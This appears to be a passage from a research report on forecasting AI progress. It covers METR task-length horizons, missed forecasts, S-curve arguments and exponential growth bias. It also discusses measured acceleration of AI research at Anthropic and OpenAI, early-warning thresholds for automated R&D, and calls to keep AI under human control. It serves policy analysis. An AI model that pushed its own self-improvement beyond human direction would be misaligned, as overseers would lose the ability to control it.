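### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's measure of task length has no upper limit, which makes it a better test of how people forecast exponential growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR turns test results into a task length. Each AI system attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that links the system's chance of success, p, to the time, t, that a skilled person needs:

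log[p/(1 − p)] = c − d·log<sub>2</sub>t

Here c reflects the system's ability and d sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so t = 2<sup>c/d</sup>. METR calls this length the system's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours, since it often finishes much faster than a person would.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170 and got shorter doubling times for recent years:

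| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimate for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR reused its old figures for the earliest systems. The shorter recent doubling times could mean that growth is super-exponential, or that it sped up once and then continued at a steady, faster rate. The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. With the larger set, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look faster.

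The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She relied mostly on the long-run trend and raised the answer a little in case recent growth was faster. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR's revised estimate for that system is 5.3 hours. If the horizon grew from there at the doubling times measured since 2019, 2023 and 2024, it would reach about 19, 37 and 90 hours, respectively, a year later. A forecaster who compounds correctly can therefore still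 be wrong by a factor of more than four because of the period used to estimate the growth rate.

Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

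METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was too low, and the March guess may turn out to be too high. Both comparisons are rough because the tasks changed.

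Whether AI progress looks exponential also depends on the unit. In METR's formula, the horizon doubles whenever c/d rises by 1, so a steady yearly rise in c/d produces exponential growth in hours. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks without converting them into human time, has recently risen by about 15.5 points a year, according to Cotra. Forecasting a 15-point rise in the index can therefore be much the same as forecasting several doublings of the horizon. Someone who always extrapolates linearly would forecast the index well but underestimate the horizon.

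### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. The project's early 2026 review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 months.

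The 65% figure combines predictions that missed by very different amounts. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the project did not want to dominate the result.

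Two of the misses had little to do with projecting growth. The project had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI software research in early 2025, so its later figures started from too high a base. Its published graph of task length also contained an error. METR's measurements were running at 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace in the model the graph was meant to show.

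Critics say the larger error is treating these measurements as a guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

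Much of that gap comes from differences between kinds of task. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's usual work. A forecast of METR's measure can therefore be right while a forecast of AI's usefulness based on it is too high. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either projection implied, which messier tasks alone would not explain.

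METR's November update found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is unclear how far the resulting gains carry over to work that requires judgment.

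*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

### The argument that growth will level off

The main challenge to METR's exponential trend is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and put its turning point, after which growth slows, at June 6, 2025. This kind of curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. METR's estimates for the best systems that spring and summer were around 100 minutes, so the fit implies a ceiling of between three and four hours.

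Ge and colleagues' curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledge that the two fits minimize different kinds of error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally for early and recent systems. Ge and colleagues measured error on the horizon itself, so the few most recent systems largely determine which curve has the lower error.

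Their main argument is about what drives progress. They treat a system's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning:

ability = g<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + g<sub>2</sub> × reasoning)

Base models and reasoning each follow their own S-shaped curve, and the constants g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub> set how much each contributes. When base models began to level off, reasoning took over, so combined progress still looked exponential. They estimate that base models reached their turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. On this view, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. They concede that continued exponential growth is also plausible and that the data alone cannot rule out either possibility.

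The simple S-shaped curve failed within two weeks. Ge and colleagues dated their paper February 9, 2026. Eleven days later, METR added its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the low end of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the curve's implied ceiling. The two-technology model is harder to refute, because any further growth could reflect a new breakthrough. METR's horizons were still doubling in November, five months after the estimated turning point for reasoning. METR also objects to S-shaped fits in general, because early data hardly constrain the ceiling.

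In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used the episode to argue that knowing growth must level off does not tell anyone when it will. He also cites United Nations forecasters, who have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to steady, but the rates kept falling. Official energy forecasters, in his other example, have repeatedly expected growth in solar power to flatten, but solar power kept growing at about the same rate.

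Alexander suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. Under the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. Counting the current era of AI as seven years old gives it a 78% chance of lasting at least two more years and a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more.

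The rule is a weak basis for a forecast. Its result depends on the start date, and counting from 2017, when Alexander says the dramatic improvement began, raises the chance that the trend lasts two more years to 82%. The rule also predicts only when a trend will change, not whether growth will then slow down or speed up. Alexander chose examples in which people expected a slowdown too early, but the carbon-capture forecasts of 2022 were for fast growth that never came. His narrower claim holds up better. He argues that anyone who predicts that AI will level off below a particular point should explain what will stop it there.

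Some recent evidence suggests that progress is accelerating. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but found no decisive evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

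### What could show that the bias caused a miss

Someone with exponential growth bias would have roughly the right growth rate in mind and still forecast too low a figure. A forecast that turns out too low is therefore not in itself evidence of the bias. Checking for the bias requires both the forecast and the growth rate behind it, but AI surveys rarely record the growth rate.

The revenue forecast for 2025 shows that the size of an error is not enough to identify exponential growth bias as its cause. Revenue grew from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, or about 14% a month. Someone who knew that monthly rate but ignored compounding would have predicted $17 billion, close to the median forecast of $16 billion. But respondents' explanations suggest a different mistake. Many multiplied the starting figure by two or three. That is a sensible way to project exponential growth for one year, but the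 multiples they chose were too small.

Unclear questions are another possible cause. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, two had clearly predicted revenue for the whole year instead of annualized revenue, and 22 gave explanations too vague to classify. Cotra misread the question the same way, but concluded that this had not affected her answer because she had multiplied the figure supplied.

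The reference figures in a survey question can also lead people with the same beliefs to give different forecasts. AI Digest updated its figures several weeks after its survey opened, so some people were shown a starting score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified and others about 72%. Some of those shown the lower score gave lower forecasts.

People could also make low forecasts by rounding cautiously, choosing a familiar number because the one their reasoning implies looks extreme. The round answers about public concern suggest that people do round, but those answers were too high. Researchers would need to ask forecasters for their calculations to find out whether rounding lowers growth forecasts.

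An unexpected new method makes everyone's forecasts too low, including those of people who judge compounding correctly. Participants in the 2022 tournament had no trend for reasoning models to extend, because OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. The rise in FrontierMath scores from 2% to 24% with a single model looks more like the result of a new method than the result of misjudging a growth curve.

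A survey could separate the bias from most of these causes by randomly assigning respondents to forecast either METR's horizon a year ahead or only its doubling time. Starting from 40 hours, a doubling time of four months implies a horizon of 320 hours after a year. If the median forecasts were four months in the doubling-time group and 100 hours in the horizon group, the difference would be strong evidence of exponential growth bias, because both groups would have the same information and the same uncertainty about new methods. A straight line also gives 100 hours if the horizon rose by 20 hours in the past four months and people expect it to keep rising by that amount every four months.

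## What the bias implies for noticing self-accelerating AI progress

Nobody has yet shown that exponential growth bias distorts how people see AI, but some writers argue that it does. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog essay, compares AI with COVID-19 in early 2020, when news outlets said it was too soon to be alarmed by a virus with 300 cases outside China. The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling about twice a year, a rate that would increase it about a millionfold in a decade. The essay concedes that AI progress could plateau, and that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for the virus.

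Applied to self-accelerating progress, the argument has four steps, and researchers have measured only parts of it:

| Step | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator of AI ability grows exponentially or faster | METR's task length has doubled every few months, and faster recently | The growth continues, and the indicator tracks the abilities that matter |
| Observers see the growth | Companies and outside testers publish some figures | The figures arrive in time and cover the strongest systems |
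| Observers project it too low | People do this with savings, epidemics and plain numbers | They do the same with AI |
| Observers act late | Very little, since no study has traced officials' delays in the pandemic to the bias | They would act sooner if they projected correctly |

### A threshold 128 times away

Suppose an indicator has doubled in the last four months, and the threshold that matters is 128 times today's level, or seven doublings away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about the same pace for the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete. For a system that now completes 40-hour tasks, the threshold would be tasks that take a person about two and a half years.

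| Assumption about growth | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Next doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last | 21 months |
| Every doubling takes four months | 28 months |
| Levy and Tasoff's formula with a = 0.6 and four-month periods | 41 months |
| Straight line through the last four months | 85 years |

The straight line takes so long to reach the threshold because the indicator rose by only half of today's level in the last four months. It has to rise by 127 times today's level, which takes 254 four-month periods at that rate. The person with an a of 0.6, about the median in Levy and Tasoff's survey, expects the indicator to reach the threshold 13 months later than it does if the doubling time is constant, and 20 months later if the doubling time shrinks.

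The 41-month estimate uses a value of *a* from questions about money. Levy and Tasoff told people the interest rate and how often it applied, but someone who follows AI has to work out the growth rate and may doubt that it will last. The estimate also depends on what the person treats as one period. The same person would expect 45 months with one-month periods and 35 with one-year periods. Setting *a* to 0.31, which reproduces the median Swiss student's estimate for a fast epidemic, gives 70 months with four-month periods. The older formula, with an exponent share (β) of 0.2 and α set to 1, gives 140. All of these estimates are later than the correct 28 months, but they vary too much to predict how late a real observer would be.

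Observers can also update their estimates. If the indicator keeps doubling every four months and people project again from the latest figures, their errors shrink as the threshold approaches:

| Months from today | Actual time left | Expected with a = 0.6 | Expected with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 months | 41 months | 85 years |
| 12 | 16 months | 22 months | 10 years |
| 20 | 8 months | 9.5 months | 2 years |
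| 24 | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |

Suppose preparations take a year, and people check the indicator every four months and start preparing once they expect it to reach the threshold within 12 months. Someone who compounds correctly starts with 12 months left, the person with an a of 0.6 starts with eight, and the person who draws a straight line starts with four. The bias therefore delays the last two by four and eight months, far less than the 85-year estimate suggests, but even a four-month delay matters if the work takes 12 months.

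The bias would matter less if the threshold were closer. In March 2026, Cotra pointed out on Planned Obsolescence that people can split a month of work into separate pieces much more easily than an hour of work. If that held for all long projects, AI systems that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, but if it did, the threshold might be only a doubling or two away, and even a linear forecast would be off by months instead of decades.

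### Researchers

Researchers who track AI progress plot it on logarithmic scales and can calculate where a trend leads, so they are unlikely to mistake exponential growth for linear growth. They are more likely to assume that the growth rate is constant when it is rising. In the example, they would expect progress to reach the threshold in 28 months instead of 21.

The acceleration is hard to see at first. After eight months, the accelerating indicator is only 9% above the one with a constant doubling time, and after a year it is 32% above. ErnestScribbler's check of METR's data found that the estimate for a single AI system could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The two indicators don't differ by that much until month 18, three months before the accelerating one reaches the threshold. Researchers who combine many measurements could detect the change earlier.

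Noticing acceleration also requires the right data. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that scores on the company's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Data on unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made that argument much harder to defend. Outside researchers lacked those data, so better arithmetic could not have corrected their estimates.

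Informed people were still surprised. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra considers the finding the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks it points to much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response.

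These surprises are poor evidence of exponential growth bias. Greenblatt was estimating how much AI was speeding up the work, which people can underestimate even if they calculate compound growth perfectly. A researcher would show the bias by accepting the 1.9 figure and still projecting too little progress from it.

### Officials

Officials usually depend on summaries, and a summary can hide an acceleration before anyone tries to project it. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company's private report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading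 indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

People can also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" a stronger threshold, for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met that threshold. Anthropic had the data and people who could do the calculations, so the dispute is about uncertain measurements and how to apply a definition.

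Officials need warning because passing laws and building institutions takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, so that consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions would come in quick succession. An official might then have to make several such decisions, rather than one, in the 12 months from the earlier example.

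Some officials warn of acceleration. On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. Such warnings are evidence against the idea that officials generally fail to see where AI could lead, though they don't show how soon any government will act.

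Governments can also decline to act for reasons that have little to do with growth. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. An official who holds that view might oppose a slowdown even more firmly after learning that progress is exponential, because falling behind would then have worse consequences.

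### The public

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. This appears at first to contradict the idea that people underestimate AI progress.

The poll, though, asked people to judge the pace of AI, not to project it. Someone who expects AI to improve in a straight line can still think that is too fast for workers or regulators to adapt, and someone who welcomes exponential growth can expect it and call the pace about right. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the local interstate and feared losing the job, a clear idea of where AI is heading that includes no date.

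About eight in ten adults in the poll also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most of the public may therefore support precautions without projecting AI progress accurately. An accurate projection might make precautions seem more urgent to them, but when Menon and Zhang gave Americans different dates for the arrival of AI that could replace workers, earlier dates did not make them more worried.

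### Indicators that stop at 100%

The 128-fold example applies only to an indicator with no upper limit. Many published indicators are percentages, which can double only a few times before they reach 100%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, includes estimates of how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. After one more doubling, to 92%, it could not double again.

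A better way to project a success rate is to use the odds, the number of successes per failure. The odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in those seven months, a factor of 2.85. The table shows what happens if each later seven-month period brings the same rise in percentage points, the same percentage growth or the same growth in the odds.

| Date | Same rise in points | Same percentage growth | Same growth in the odds |
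|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| May 2027 | 69% | 92% | 71% |
| December 2027 | 92% | Impossible | 87% |
| July 2028 | Impossible | Impossible | 95% |

For the next seven months, the straight line nearly matches the projection from the odds, and after that it is too high. Projecting a success rate in a straight line is therefore not the mistake it would be for an indicator with no ceiling. The bigger danger is that observers mistake steady improvement for a plateau. If the odds keep growing at the same rate, the gains in the success rate shrink from 25 points to 16 and then 8, even though the agents are improving as steadily as before.

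METR's formula, which relates the odds of success to the length of a task, can convert such percentages into the task length at which agents succeed half the time, a measure with no upper limit. On tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI's agents improved from 13% to 35%. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the formula implies that this length was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. This is only a rough estimate from four numbers.

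EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned to give agents the tasks they do well, the rise in estimated success rates exaggerates the agents' improvement. If researchers trusted agents with harder work, the rise understates it.

An indicator with no upper limit can still be measured with a test that has one. METR's earlier task set had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a system passes nearly every task, the test can no longer measure how long a task the system could complete. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still say the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.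 If testers run out of hard tasks, even observers with accurate intuitions about exponential growth could miss a rising growth rate.

### Seeing runaway growth where there is none

Observers can also perceive a speed-up that hasn't happened. In a randomized trial (METR, 2025), software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools. But it shows that people can mistake a slowdown for a speed-up, and their impressions are part of the evidence on whether AI research is accelerating.

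Measures of effort can make progress look faster than it is. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, according to an earlier *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI, and $2,400 a day in October. If use kept quadrupling every two months, the median researcher would be using almost $10 million a day a year later. That won't happen, and part of the increase came from shifts to more expensive models. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest, because researchers also need computing power and good judgment about what to try.

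Cotra estimates that researchers would currently have to become about ten times as productive to double the pace of AI progress, if the computing power used for training grows no faster than before. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the necessary increase in labour is the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra's figure is higher because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Someone who learned that AI had made researchers ten times as productive might wrongly conclude that AI was improving ten times as fast.

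In the same model, progress could accelerate further or slow down. Because ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution to research has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. If it does, better systems could speed up research again, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the contribution stops growing, progress slows towards its old rate. A measurement of the present speed-up can't by itself show which will happen.

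The measurement is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the data are analysed. A year of progress at the old pace would take about 11 months at the low end and about four at the high end. With models from all developers included, METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

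One unusual model can also look like a new trend. After the release of Mythos, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because the model was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in computing power. The choice of examples can even reverse the impression. Anthropic illustrates acceleration with models that managed tasks of four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Task length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so these figures alone would suggest that growth had slowed.

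Acting on a false alarm does harm. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help to align AI systems and build defences against attacks, and an unnecessary halt would delay that work. Officials who announced an explosion that never came might also find it harder to win support for precautions later. Let F be the harm from preparing needlessly and L the extra harm from preparing too late. Preparing now is worthwhile when the chance of acceleration is greater than F/(F + L). The chance has to be above 50% if F and L are equal, but only above 10% if L is nine times F.

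Exponential growth bias would distort this decision by making the chance of soon reaching a dangerous level seem too small. That doesn't mean officials should assume the fastest growth to correct for it. They can also make F smaller by choosing measures that are easy to reverse. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power used for one type of training on them fell by 59% the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the lost amount. The restriction therefore left little computing power idle, though for the same reason such a measure may not slow a company much overall.

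### Reporting AI progress to reduce the bias

OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. If they did, the form of the reports could matter as well as their content. In the Swiss experiment, people did better with doubling times than with growth rates, and better still when they estimated how long an epidemic would take to reach a given size. A company could therefore report that the indicator in the example has doubled in four months and, at that pace, would reach the threshold in 28 months. It could add that the indicator would be at 8 times today's level after one year and 64 times after two.

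The same report should include dates for other growth rates, because the German students who learned to keep doubling case numbers would have badly overestimated the real epidemic. The threshold is 21 months away if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 56 months away if the doubling time lengthens to eight months. For percentages such as OpenAI's success rates, a company could add the odds or an equivalent task length, so that smaller gains near 100% don't look like a plateau. Logarithmic graphs would make a steady trend easier to extend, but readers would need the values printed beside the points.

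News stories already use some of this language, with mixed results. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months but describes it as the time AI takes to get "twice as good", although METR measures the length of tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, which a reader could take to mean that the systems are twice as capable. Bot Mutiny's explanation that the company made roughly two years of progress in one is harder to misread. It also expresses the change in terms of time, which people judged more accurately in the Swiss experiment.

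No published trial appears to have tested any of these formats on AI indicators. The Swiss students had no reason to doubt the growth rate in their question, whereas a reader who thinks AI progress is about to stall could understand a doubling time and still reject the projected date. A trial would therefore have to record the growth rate each reader expects. It would also need some indicators that later level off, to check whether a format that helps people notice acceleration sooner also makes them see it where there is none.
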